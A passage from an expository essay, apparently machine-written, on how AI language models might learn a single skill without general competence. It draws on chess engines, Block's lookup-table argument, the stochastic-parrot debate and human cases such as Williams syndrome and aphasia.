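# How an AI system could learn one skill without general competence, and how to tell

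## What it means to have a skill without the abilities that usually go with it

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text and then produces text. Current models hold conversations in many languages, write software and solve hard problems in mathematics. It is less clear how well a model's success at one of these tasks predicts its success at the others. Human abilities usually occur together, so one ability is good evidence of others. Someone who can talk fluently about a holiday can generally also plan one, work out what it cost and find the way around a new town, so listeners assume these abilities when they hear the person talk.

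*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) calls this assumption the "good at language -> good at thought" fallacy and traces it to ordinary conversation, where sentences come from a thinking person. Alan Turing relied on the same link in 1950, when he proposed to test machine intelligence by having a judge converse with a person and a machine and decide which was which. The habit is so strong that people credited even Eliza, a very basic chatbot of the 1960s, with intelligence. The paper also describes a second form of the error, "bad at thought -> bad at language", which critics commit when they take a model's lapses in common sense as proof that it is a poor model of language. The two claims are logically equivalent, so a single fluent system that cannot reason would refute both. Calling the inference a fallacy means only that fluency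 doesn't establish whether a particular model can reason.

A *skill* is reliable performance on one kind of task, however the performer achieves it. *General competence* is the ability to handle many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones, using abilities that those tasks share. A *narrow pathway* is a way of learning one skill without also gaining the other abilities that accompany it in people. General competence comes in degrees, and people are uneven too. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) point out in *Large Language Models* that someone who excels at logic may be a terrible composer.

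### The precedent of chess

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He speculated that a program that strong would have general intelligence and might turn down a game because it was bored and preferred to talk about poetry.

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Deep Blue worked mainly by search. It looked ahead through an enormous number of possible continuations, scored the resulting positions with an evaluation system that its makers had built in, and used the scores to choose its move. It played chess superbly but could do nothing else. After Kasparov won an earlier match in February 1996, Davis wrote in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that Deep Blue could not answer the question "What is checkmate?" or work out whether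 a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Davis still thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper, because Kasparov had won that match by stepping back from the game and finding where the machine was weak. That ability was not enough for Kasparov to win in 1997.

Hofstadter had already changed his mind. The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times story from the week after the 1996 match, quotes him: "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He said a program can bypass deep thinking in chess the way one can fly without flapping wings. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, used the same comparison in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997) to argue the opposite: an airplane really does fly, so Deep Blue really does think about chess, and it knows a tremendous amount about "an incredibly narrow area". Herbert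 Simon, who had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be champion within ten years, also called it thinking, because the program discarded useless possibilities instead of examining everything. The philosopher John Searle compared it to a pocket calculator. Deep Blue was strong at chess despite being so narrow, and although these men disagreed about the word "thinking", none of them supposed that its skill at chess came with an ability to do anything else.

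Chess, though, is relatively easy to play well without general competence because, as Searle remarked, both players can see everything and every position has a best move. Conversation has neither property. Much of what people know can also be put into words, as Mahowald and colleagues observe, so a system that learns from words might pick up a good deal of it. Deep Blue makes it reasonable to doubt that fluency shows general competence, but testing whether it does in language models requires evidence from those models.

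### The form of language and its uses

Mahowald and colleagues distinguish skill with language itself from the abilities that usually go with it. *Formal linguistic competence* is getting grammar, word forms and word choice right. In "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep," for example, the verb has to agree with "dogs", even though the singular "bedroom" is closer to it. *Functional linguistic competence* is using language to do things that need reasoning, world knowledge, tracking a situation or understanding people. Their example of a sentence that depends on reasoning is "You're 15, you can't go to a bar." Besides getting the grammar right, the speaker has to know that there is an age limit and compare it with 15.

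The distinction between formal and functional competence divides knowledge of word meaning into two parts. Knowing which words can fill which slot in a sentence is formal, and general knowledge about the things words stand for is functional. Mahowald and colleagues base the distinction on evidence that separate brain areas handle language and other thinking, though some neuroscientists dispute this reading of the evidence.

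In 2024 they judged that models' formal competence in English was close to human and their functional competence patchy. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, still saw a gap, but noted that further training had markedly improved reasoning. Models have changed since both papers, but the distinction remains useful because testers can use it to decide what to look for besides good prose.

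It is hard to test a language model's reasoning separately from its skill with language. A person who has lost most language to a stroke can still show thought by playing chess or composing music. But a model that works only in text has to take every reasoning test in words, and van Dijk and colleagues argue that a good score may therefore come partly from verbal links between question and answer. They also argue that a model may fail a test because the test doesn't bring out an ability the model has.

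### How developers train a language model

Training begins with *pre-training*, in which developers gather text from across the internet, cut it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and have the model predict each token from those before it. Given "The capital city of the Netherlands is", an untrained model guesses more or less at random. The training program compares the guess with the word that followed in the text, "Amsterdam", and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections) to make that word slightly more likely next time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

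The resulting model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions, so developers train it further. In *supervised fine-tuning*, they give it example answers to imitate. If another model, usually a stronger one, wrote the examples, this is called *distillation*. According to the survey, researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 such examples. In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes its own attempts, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. The score may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. Developers also train many recent models to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

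Nobody specifies at any stage of training how the model should arrive at its output. Training strengthens whatever internal process predicted the word, matched the example or earned the score. That process can be a real calculation, or recall of a stored sentence if the same sentence comes up again.

Learning to predict the next word can give a model general abilities but doesn't guarantee them, and researchers disagree about how much it can teach. Mahowald and colleagues hold that it lets a model master formal competence but not necessarily functional competence. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, has argued that when we ask a model about the Dutch capital, we are really asking only which word is likely to come next. Van Dijk and colleagues reply that a simple objective can still produce complicated abilities. Models that learn to predict words also come to represent sentences as phrases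 nested inside phrases, although nobody trained them to do so. In the experiments in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026), slight changes to the training data could leave a network that learns small invented languages unable to apply rules consistently. Yet the paper also grants that there may be nothing "mere" about predicting the next word when the text covers nearly all recorded human thought.

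### Six explanations of a single skill

A model's good score on a chemistry exam is compatible with at least six accounts of what it learned. These accounts predict different results on unfamiliar questions.

| Explanation | Everyday example | What to expect on unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | A pupil recites last year's answer key | Failure as soon as the question differs in a way that matters |
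| Surface statistics | A phone keyboard offers "birthday" after "happy" | Plausible wording, with correctness left to chance |
| Imitation of a demonstrator | An apprentice copies the master's movements without the reasons for them | The right manner, but growing errors away from the demonstrated cases |
| A collection of heuristics | A speller relies on "i before e except after c" | Success where a rule happens to fit, and predictable mistakes where none does |
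| A special-purpose mechanism | A pocket calculator multiplies | Success on new cases of the same task, and no help with any other |
| Shared general abilities | A good card player learns a new game from its rules | Gradual decline on the task, and a head start on other tasks |

A *heuristic* is a rule of thumb that gives the right answer on some inputs but is not guaranteed to work on the rest. Shared general abilities are the alternative to the other five explanations, which are all narrow pathways. New questions of the same kind can reveal stored answers, but they cannot distinguish a special-purpose mechanism from general ability, because a system with either one should succeed. A tester needs a different task to tell those two apart.

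The purest example of surface statistics is an older technology, the n-gram model, a table of how often short runs of words occur. Mahowald and colleagues show one, built from *Moby Dick*, completing "The meaning of life is" with "gulped and gone, bleeds with keenest anguish". Such tables did not represent similarity between words. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) notes that an n-gram model could not treat "Anna likes cats" and "Lily loves dogs" as alike. Today's models represent words as learned lists of numbers, in which related words can lie close together, so they can apply a pattern from one sentence to the other. Anyone who explains a modern model by statistics has to mean statistics of this richer kind. Stored answers are also limited, because a table big enough to cover every conversation exists only in philosophers' thought experiments.

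Chess has examples of both imitation and something close to a special-purpose mechanism. Stockfish, the strongest chess engine according to *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), relies on search, as Deep Blue did. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a network that learned by supervised training to approximate Stockfish's evaluations without searching. The network reproduces much of Stockfish's output and plays at grandmaster level against people, but it remains weaker than Stockfish, and the researchers could not say whether a larger network would close the gap.

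Leela Chess Zero's networks learned by playing against themselves, without a teacher of that sort, and without search they achieve higher ratings than the imitator. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines one of them, BT4, which takes in the 64 squares of the board and proposes a move in a single pass. BT4 won all five of its games against a human player rated above 2100, a strong club standard, but it cannot hold a conversation or play draughts. Its playing strength alone does not show whether it contains one sound mechanism or a huge number of good heuristics. Finding out requires looking inside the network.

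### What counts as unfamiliar

An input is *out of distribution* when it is unlike the examples the model trained on. A question that seems unusual to an examiner may have appeared on many websites, and companies rarely publish their training data, so testers usually have to estimate how closely a question resembles that data.

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, made the estimate with three sets of 500 positions. The familiar set came from openings that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. For the intermediate set, they played ten random legal moves for each side and discarded any position found in the database. For the out-of-distribution set, they placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random. They propose measuring generalization by dividing average performance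 on unfamiliar positions by average performance on familiar ones. A ratio near 1 means that unfamiliarity barely affects the model's performance, provided that the model beat random play on the familiar positions.

Pleiss and colleagues tested general-purpose language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 along with a Claude and a Gemini model, and play worsened from each set of positions to the next. On the scattered boards, models with little or no step-by-step reasoning did no better than a program that picks legal moves at random. Reasoning helped, though each extra step helped less on unfamiliar boards. All the models also proposed illegal moves far more often on unfamiliar boards, which Pleiss and colleagues regard as their most robust evidence, since the rules are the same in every position. The evidence is good, but some of the increase may be due to the positions being harder as well as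 stranger, because random placement can leave a king in check, and a player in check has few legal moves.

The results fit a mixture of the table's rows better than any single row. With the same weights, a model can recall a well-known opening, use rules of thumb a little later in the game, and fail on a board that no game would produce. The same may hold across subjects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* described the models of late 2025 as "jagged" because they did well on difficult tests but failed at some basic tasks. A model could do arithmetic with a sound special-purpose mechanism, recite historical facts from memory, and use general abilities for programming. It therefore makes sense to judge whether a skill is narrow one skill at a time, over a stated range of inputs.

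## Arguments from principle: what fluent behaviour does and does not require

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds sensible conversations by looking up every reply. Programmers first list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which at least one party always responds sensibly. The list is finite because English has a finite number of words and people can type only so many in an hour. When a judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine searches for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on until the hour is up.

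Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the cleverness in its replies belongs to the programmers who thought of them. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other, so that his games are excellent but are no evidence of his own skill.

Block was attacking a definition that equates intelligence with the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. If a machine could have that capacity without intelligence, the definition is wrong, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. This is a point of logic, so no experiment could overturn it, though philosophers dispute how to read the example. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

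### How big the table would have to be

A speaker who knows 10,000 words can form (10⁴)²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, different strings of 20 words, which is close to common estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of these strings are nonsense, and Block used lower figures. He took an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, arbitrarily assumed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations.

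According to Gilestro's *The Mimicry Trap*, the publicly downloadable model Llama 3.1 70B has about 70 billion parameters (weights), which take up about 140 gigabytes. A table of all 10⁸⁰ strings would have more than 10⁶⁹ entries for each parameter. Even Block's 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences come to about 14,000 per parameter, without counting the ways to combine them into conversations.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a machine could converse using a lookup table if it had the whole universe for storage. Speech at 200 words a minute, with about 5 bits of information per word, carries about 16.7 bits a second. There are therefore about 2 to the power 16.7t different conversations lasting t seconds, and a store of N bits runs out after roughly log₂(N) / 16.7 seconds. Shieber generously allowed one bit per Planck volume, which is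 far smaller than an atomic nucleus, in a space about the size of the universe. N is then about 5 × 10¹⁸³, and the conversation lasts 37 seconds. Each further second multiplies the storage needed by about 100,000, so a universe ten times as wide would add only 0.6 seconds. If the machine must also be small enough for its signals to arrive in time, the limit drops to 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a terabit in every cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds.

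Block had expected this objection. He answered that a merely conceivable machine is enough to refute a definition, even if physics forbids it. He also suggested a smaller hybrid, with a limited stock of stored conversations and some tricks like those of the chatbot Eliza, which might do as well in the Turing test as most people. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) rejects the hybrid and insists that the table be exhaustive, without help from vaguely imagined tricks. That rule is fair in a debate about definitions, but anyone trying to explain a real model should take the hybrid seriously, since it needs neither an impossible table nor general ability.

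### What the count proves

The count rules out a complete table. Any system that can talk at length about whatever comes up must give replies that nobody stored, so it has to compress, building its answers from something shorter than a list of them, such as rules, patterns or procedures. Gilestro makes the same point by comparing the size of a model with that of its training data. He puts Llama's training text at 4 to 15 terabytes, 30 to 100 times the size of the model.

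But compression can be unintelligent. As Gilestro notes, the file-compression program gzip exploits repetition without understanding anything, and models do memorise particular test questions, rare facts and whole passages. There is plenty of room for this, because 140 gigabytes would hold the plain text of over 100,000 books, and the questions examiners ask are a tiny fraction of those they could ask. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) cites experiments in which networks learned millions of labels that researchers had assigned at random. Since the labels followed no rule, the networks could only have memorised them.

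The count also does not show that a model has learned one general mechanism. Gilestro describes a network with 50 million parameters that learned to track the state of a chessboard from written lists of moves. A model with 70 billion parameters has room for 1,400 networks of that size, each serving a single subject. Such a bundle would far outperform any table, but none of its skills would help with the others.

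Retrieval can also be approximate. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, describes a toy translator that sorts English words by the pairs of letters in them. It has stored "kitten" with the French *chaton*. Given the new word "kitty", it finds the shared pairs "ki", "it" and "tt" and correctly answers *chaton*. But "kitchen" also shares three pairs with "kitten", so if that word were new too, the translator would wrongly give *chaton* again. Yetman argues that even this system has learned to represent features of its input, which makes it more than a plain lookup table. It is still a heuristic, however, and works only as far as spelling is a guide to meaning.

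Millière and Buckner propose treating lookup as a null hypothesis, an assumption that stands until evidence refutes it. Word-for-word copying supports it, and so does success that disappears when a tester rephrases the question. Correct answers count against it if the tester can show the training data contained no close copies of the questions, but a bundle of special-purpose mechanisms would also pass that test.

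### The octopus and the parrot

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argued that a system can't learn meaning from text alone, however much text it sees. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, which is what a speaker uses the expression to get across. To understand is to recover i from e. A system trained only to predict text sees the expressions without the intents, so on this definition it can't learn how the two are paired.

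Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can only reply as B did to similar messages, with something like "Cool idea, great job!", and A reads a meaning into it. Then a bear attacks A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus cannot help. When Bender and Koller entered A's question into GPT-2, a model from 2019, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

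The octopus cannot recognise a stick, and it cannot work out what to do with one. Only the first inability follows from Bender and Koller's definition, and they say that the emergency calls for reasoning as well as for matching words to things. A friend giving advice by telegraph doesn't touch the sticks either, and an octopus that had listened to many survival manuals might give good advice without ever having seen a stick. Bender and Koller reply that more text would not help, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. That assumes the octopus works by memorising, but the size of Block's table shows that a good predictor has to do something else.

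A system that predicts text could do so by modelling what the text is about. Someone predicting the next move in the written record of a chess game does better by keeping track of the pieces than by counting which moves often follow which. Training that rewards good predictions should favour this kind of tracking only where a network can learn it and no simpler method predicts as well.

Yetman describes an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave a pre-trained GPT model sixty examples pairing colour names with codes for the amounts of red, green and blue. The examples all came from a limited part of the spectrum, and the model had to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the pairs were scrambled. Patel and Pavlick then shifted all the codes systematically, so that each pairing was new but the colours kept their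 distances and directions from one another. The model scored 36%. It could not have done this by remembering pairs, so it seems to have learned something about how colours are arranged, although it still missed most of them.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) cites similar evidence that researchers can map a language model's representations of words onto those of a vision model and retrieve the right visual concept. Whether this amounts to meaning depends on how meaning is defined. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that if meaning is reference, the link between a word and the thing it stands for, text-only models don't have it unless something supplies the link indirectly. They may still have what the logician Gottlob Frege called sense, roughly the thought a word conveys.

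Text may be limited in what it can teach. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports a formal result by Merrill and colleagues that a learner can imitate meaning from statements in text alone if the language is transparent in a strict sense, but that the task can become impossible for any program if an expression's value can change with context. The same overview compares a text-only model to a person born blind, whose knowledge of what animals look like agrees with that of sighted people on most points but differs on colour. If the comparison holds, text-only models should have gaps in particular areas rather than fail in all of them.

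Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave this line of argument its popular name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities and without reference to meaning. They argued that readers supply the coherence, because people interpret any fluent text as the work of someone with something to say. Yetman notes that the definition can be read as describing either the model's task or its method. It is trivially true of the task, since models do combine words according to how those words are distributed in text. If it describes the method, it amounts to the claim that models draw at random on a stored table, and the colour experiment is evidence against that.

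Bender and Koller also proposed training a model on nothing but Java programs, without any record of what the programs do, and then asking it to run one. Success would count heavily against them. Their case would be stronger if text-only models kept failing specifically on tasks that require linking words to things. They wrote that if models trained only on separate texts in two languages came to translate as well as models trained on paired translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might instead show that accurate translation needs no understanding. Anyone who explains every success this way is no longer predicting what a model will fail to do. Current models are also a less direct test than GPT-2 was, because developers train many of them on images as well and reward them for programs that run correctly. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn some meaning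 from such additional data.

### Skill that data can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet distinguished skill at a task from intelligence, which he defined as efficiency in acquiring new skills. His measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from that experience.

Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million. By Chollet's definition the quicker learner is far more intelligent, provided that nobody built knowledge of similar games into it. A high score alone is therefore weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce the skill with enough data or enough built-in knowledge. Block's machine is the extreme case. Its programmers supplied everything in advance, it learns nothing from conversation,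 and they would have to start again to make it speak French. Even Gilestro, who thinks sceptics underrate language models, grants Chollet's point that most benchmarks do not measure generalisation.

The definition is hard to apply to a language model, which can pick up a new rule from a couple of examples in its prompt, but only after training on trillions of words. If those words count as experience, the model is a very slow learner, but if they count as prior knowledge, it needs almost no experience to learn each new task. One way around this is to take the pre-training as given and measure how many examples the model needs for each of many tasks unlike anything in its training data. If it needs only a handful across the range, that is good evidence of general competence. If every new skill takes its own large supply of examples, the developer is adding skills one at a time.

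### Learning by imitation

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that language models get their abilities mainly by imitating human text. A model can produce the steps of a good argument because people wrote such steps, whether or not it could have worked them out itself. Byrnes holds that human brains do not learn this way. Over thousands of years, people invented language, science, technology and the whole economy without outside text to imitate. He very much doubts that billions of language models could do the same if sealed in a data centre for as long, with no human data or help.

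Byrnes thinks that models can arrange familiar ideas in new ways. They can handle a scene in which a pink fuzzy microphone falls from a helicopter into a stadium full of bunnies, which a person can also easily imagine. He considers learning linear algebra different, because a beginner can't understand the textbook just by reading it and has to spend days or weeks absorbing the ideas. He has this kind of learning in mind when he refers to a step away from the training data.

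Critics answer that this describes a bare language model better than it describes today's agents, which look things up, run code and keep notes. One critic describes a coding agent that started from a vague request, wrote and ran an analysis, fixed its own errors and reached conclusions that nobody had known. Developers could add such findings to the next model's training text. The critic also points out that models trained by reinforcement learning pursue goals. Byrnes replies that human writing is full of people pursuing goals, so imitation could explain that too. Byrnes also argues that a finding any reader grasps at once is not a real departure from the training data.

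That last standard is hard to use as a test, because how quickly a reader grasps a result depends on the reader and the explanation, and is weak evidence of how the machine found it. Nobody can run the sealed data centre experiment either. A smaller experiment would be to remove a whole field, such as linear algebra, from the training text and then give the model problems that need it. If the model worked out the missing ideas and built on them, that would be strong evidence against Byrnes's argument.

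Reinforcement learning offers another check, since imitation alone does not readily explain skill beyond that of every demonstrator. In chess, Leela's self-taught networks earn higher ratings than the network trained to imitate Stockfish. If reinforcement learning takes language models well past the people they learned from, including on tasks for which they were never rewarded, imitation cannot be the main explanation for their abilities. If it mostly brings out what the text already contained, Byrnes is right about where the abilities come from. Those abilities could still be general, because imitating nearly everything people have written is a very different task from copying one demonstrator. Experiments in which one model copies a stronger one can show how much ability it acquires along with the style.

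### Extrapolation directed by context

*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial, 2025) takes a position between parroting and human-like reasoning. It argues that a model extrapolates from *priors*, the expectations it formed in training, and that the prompt determines which priors it uses. On this account, the output looks like parroting when the question closely resembles the training data, and like reasoning when the answer can be extrapolated from that data. When the prompt points to no suitable material, the model makes something up.

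Their main example against the view of models as parrots is the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =". A model answers 12, having picked up the rule a + b + 1, although 11 is by far the most common continuation of "8 + 3 =" in ordinary text. This refutes the idea that a model merely gives the most common continuation of the last few words. A defender of the parrot view could correctly reply that 12 is the most likely continuation of the whole prompt, but working that out requires finding a rule and doing a sum.

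In other experiments they cite, models can sort film reviews by sentiment even when the examples label them "Foo" and "Bar" instead of positive and negative. When a random sequence contains A followed by B, models also tend to produce B after A appears again, and they can't have memorised this from training because the sequence is random. But they do this less well with tokens that are rare in the training data, so even this abstract ability still depends on what the model was trained on.

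Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues conclude that models can understand, in the limited sense used in a standard classification of educational goals, but cannot apply what they understand to a new kind of case. The difference is like that between a pupil who has learned what a verb is and picks out more verbs, and a linguist who has to work out the parts of speech of an undescribed language. On their account, the person who writes the examples in the prompt does the linguist's part. They support this with tests in which models did badly after a change to the wording or rules of a familiar task, but most of those results come from models that newer ones have since overtaken.

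They ask anyone who claims more for the models to rule out both memory and extrapolation. Testers can check for memory if they have the training data. Extrapolation is much harder to rule out, because almost any success can be explained afterwards as extrapolation from something in trillions of words of training data. Gilestro suggests that sceptics should name in advance a measurable result that would change their minds, and should accept the same result as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal.

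The extrapolation view makes a prediction that can meet this rule. Among equally difficult questions, performance should fall as the relevant material becomes rarer in the training data. The results with rare tokens fit this prediction, and so do the chess results of Pleiss and colleagues, although their strangest positions may also have been harder. A skill that held steady from common to very rare material would count against the view, as would a model that found and used a new generalisation when nothing in the prompt pointed to it. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues do not extend their account to agents, though they would hold evidence from agents to the same standard. People also do worse with unfamiliar material, so a decline alone does not show that a skill is narrow. The steepness of the decline matters, and so does whether training in one subject makes it gentler in another.

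## People whose language and reasoning come apart

Illness or unusual development can leave a person's language much stronger than their reasoning, or much weaker. Someone who speaks well but reasons poorly would show that good speech does not require good reasoning, at least in people. The opposite pattern would show that reasoning does not require good speech. Researchers have described possible cases of both, but few are as clear as they first seemed.

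### Williams syndrome

Williams syndrome is a genetic condition in which a small piece of chromosome 7 is missing. It occurs in about one in 7,500 births. People with the syndrome have an average IQ of around 60, though scores range from 20 to 106. They have particular trouble with spatial tasks and numbers.

In 1985 Ursula Bellugi of the Salk Institute began to study Crystal, a 14-year-old girl with Williams syndrome. *Early Communicative Development in Williams Syndrome* (Diez-Itza, Llona and Martínez, 2023) describes how Bellugi's group compared Crystal and two other adolescents who had the syndrome with adolescents who had Down syndrome. The three with Williams syndrome reasoned at a stage that Jean Piaget had identified in young children, and their drawings lacked structure. But they used and understood complex sentences and had excellent vocabularies, and the researchers called their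 language skills "intact". In a later comparison, six adolescents with Williams syndrome again did better on verbal tasks than a Down syndrome group of the same age and IQ.

That comparison shows that people with Williams syndrome had strong language for people with a low IQ, but not that their language was intact. Later research found problems from infancy onwards. Children usually say their first words between 9 and 12 months, but children with Williams syndrome do so after 20 months. They also seem to learn language in a different order. Most children point at things before they can name them, but nine of the ten children with Williams syndrome in one study named things before they could point or understand pointing. As adolescents and adults, they often go off topic in conversation, and Diez-Itza and colleagues report that they communicate less well than their grammar would suggest.

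Their grammar has gaps too. *Logic and felicity in the face of intellectual disability* (Achimova, Musolino and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which French speakers with the syndrome could repeat invented words but made more mistakes than other speakers in matching adjectives to the gender of nouns. An analysis of 38 studies found that people with the syndrome had weaker grammar than both typical people of the same age and younger people of the same mental age. Other researchers put their language at about the level of their mental age, or above it. The disagreement is partly about which tests and comparison groups to use, but hardly anyone still thinks their language is unaffected.

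In one study in the review, adolescents and adults with the syndrome could name as many animals, and knew as many facts about them, as a typical ten-year-old. But like preschoolers, they had no category of living things that included both animals and plants. Anyone judging them by conversation alone would probably have overestimated their understanding of biology.

Achimova and colleagues tested words with a purely logical meaning on 32 people with the syndrome, aged 11 to 47, and 32 adults without it. Participants saw, for example, three white clouds and heard "I bet that all of the clouds will turn gray." Some, none or all of the clouds then changed colour, and the voice asked whether it had been right. Other questions used "some", "not all", "two" and "or". When the bet was clearly right or wrong, the group with the syndrome answered 93% of questions correctly and the other adults 99%.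 Guessing would give 50%. The group with the syndrome found "not all" hardest, scoring about 82%. Half of them answered every "not all" question correctly, while six got fewer than half right.

In a second experiment, one speaker said that some of the trees in a picture were green, and another said that all of them were. Participants chose the better word. The scores were 96% and 99.7%.

People with the syndrome might have good memories for speech and simply remember how others use these words. Achimova and colleagues address this possibility with a case that is rare in everyday speech. If all three clouds turn gray, "some of the clouds will turn gray" is still logically true, although people seldom say "some" when they could say "all". Participants with the syndrome accepted the statement 70% of the time and the other adults 65%, a difference small enough to be chance. The participants with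 the syndrome are unlikely to have learned this from remembered examples, so the result is good evidence that they work out what the words mean.

The experiment is weaker evidence that people with Williams syndrome learned language without general ability. Typical children understand sets, negation and what follows from what by about the age of three, and the comparison group were adults, who got nearly everything right. Without a group of young children of the same mental age, the experiment cannot show that the participants' language was more advanced than their other abilities. Achimova and colleagues suspect that language, spatial and number skills all develop in the typical way in Williams syndrome, but more slowly, and they doubt that language is completely separate from other abilities.

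### Christopher

Christopher, as he is known in the literature, was born in England in 1962 and lived in sheltered accommodation because he could not look after himself. Smith and Tsimpli (1991), in *Linguistic modularity?*, report that he found it very difficult to do up a button, yet could translate from about sixteen languages into English at roughly the speed of reading aloud. At 13 he had a verbal IQ of 89 and a nonverbal IQ of 42. At 28 he scored 121 in English, 114 in German and 110 in French on a vocabulary test with an average of 100. Smith, Tsimpli and colleagues, in *The Signs of a Savant*, later reported that he knew more than twenty languages but could not play noughts and crosses.

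His translations were impressive and strange. He began at once and went word by word, and became distressed if anyone asked him to think about the whole passage first. Translating from Swedish, he described a cat purring on someone's lap as a cat that "spins in her knee". In a Hindi story, he translated *magar*, which can mean "but" or "crocodile", as "but" at the point where the crocodile appeared. He did not seem to mind when the result made no sense.

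In English, though, Christopher could reason about what people meant. Smith and Tsimpli gave him 35 short dialogues. In one, John offers Mary coffee and she replies that it would keep her awake. Christopher correctly concluded that she had not accepted, and he got nearly all the others right too. He therefore had at least some of the reasoning ability that ordinary conversation needs.

Smith and Tsimpli came to see Christopher as proof that language needs no support from other abilities. Bates (1997), in *On Language Savants and the Structure of the Mind*, replied that his nonverbal scores were those of a child between 5 and 10, whereas typical children learn most of their grammar between 18 months and 3 years. Grammar therefore can't require more general ability than a toddler has, and Christopher had more than that. To show that grammar requires none, researchers would have to find someone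 who learned it without the abilities of a two-year-old. People with Williams syndrome don't meet that condition, because they start learning grammar only when their general ability is close to that of a typical two-year-old. This strong objection applies to every case of good language with low IQ described here.

Bates also doubted that Christopher's ability with foreign languages needed a special explanation, since he spent most of his waking hours on them. She compared him to a college student with an IQ of about 100 who learned, in about 230 hours of training, to recall strings of nearly 80 random digits. Christopher was best at vocabulary and word endings and weaker at sentence structure, where he tended to use English word order. When Smith and Tsimpli taught him an invented language called Epun, he was worse than four ordinary learners at its arbitrary rules of sentence structure.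 His ability with foreign languages looks like a narrow skill that a person with modest general ability can build with enough practice and a good memory.

### Reasoning after the loss of language

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, often a stroke. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* (Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues, 2021) describes two men, S.A. and P.R., whose illnesses had destroyed most of the language areas on the left side of the brain. Neither could name any of 60 pictures aloud, and they did no better than chance at telling "the man kills the lion" from "the lion kills the man". They could still match most single words to pictures, so they had lost grammar and speech more completely than vocabulary.

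Both men did well on Raven's matrices, a test of choosing the piece that completes a pattern. On the easier, coloured version, S.A. scored 36 out of 36 and P.R. scored 34. On the harder version, S.A. scored 53 out of 60 and P.R. scored 36.

Ivanova and colleagues then used the same set of drawings for two tasks. Each drawing showed one person doing something to another, either plausibly (a policeman arresting a criminal) or implausibly (the criminal arresting the policeman).

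| Task | S.A. | P.R. | Healthy people of similar age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the event in the drawing plausible? | 91.0% | 84.6% | 95.7% |
| Does this sentence match the drawing? | 60.8% | 46.4% | 98.3% |

Guessing would give 50% on either task. Healthy people found the sentence task slightly easier than the plausibility task, so greater difficulty does not explain why the patients failed it. P.R. scored clearly below the healthy group even on plausibility, but both men could work out who was doing what to whom, and whether it made sense, even though they could not follow a simple sentence about it.

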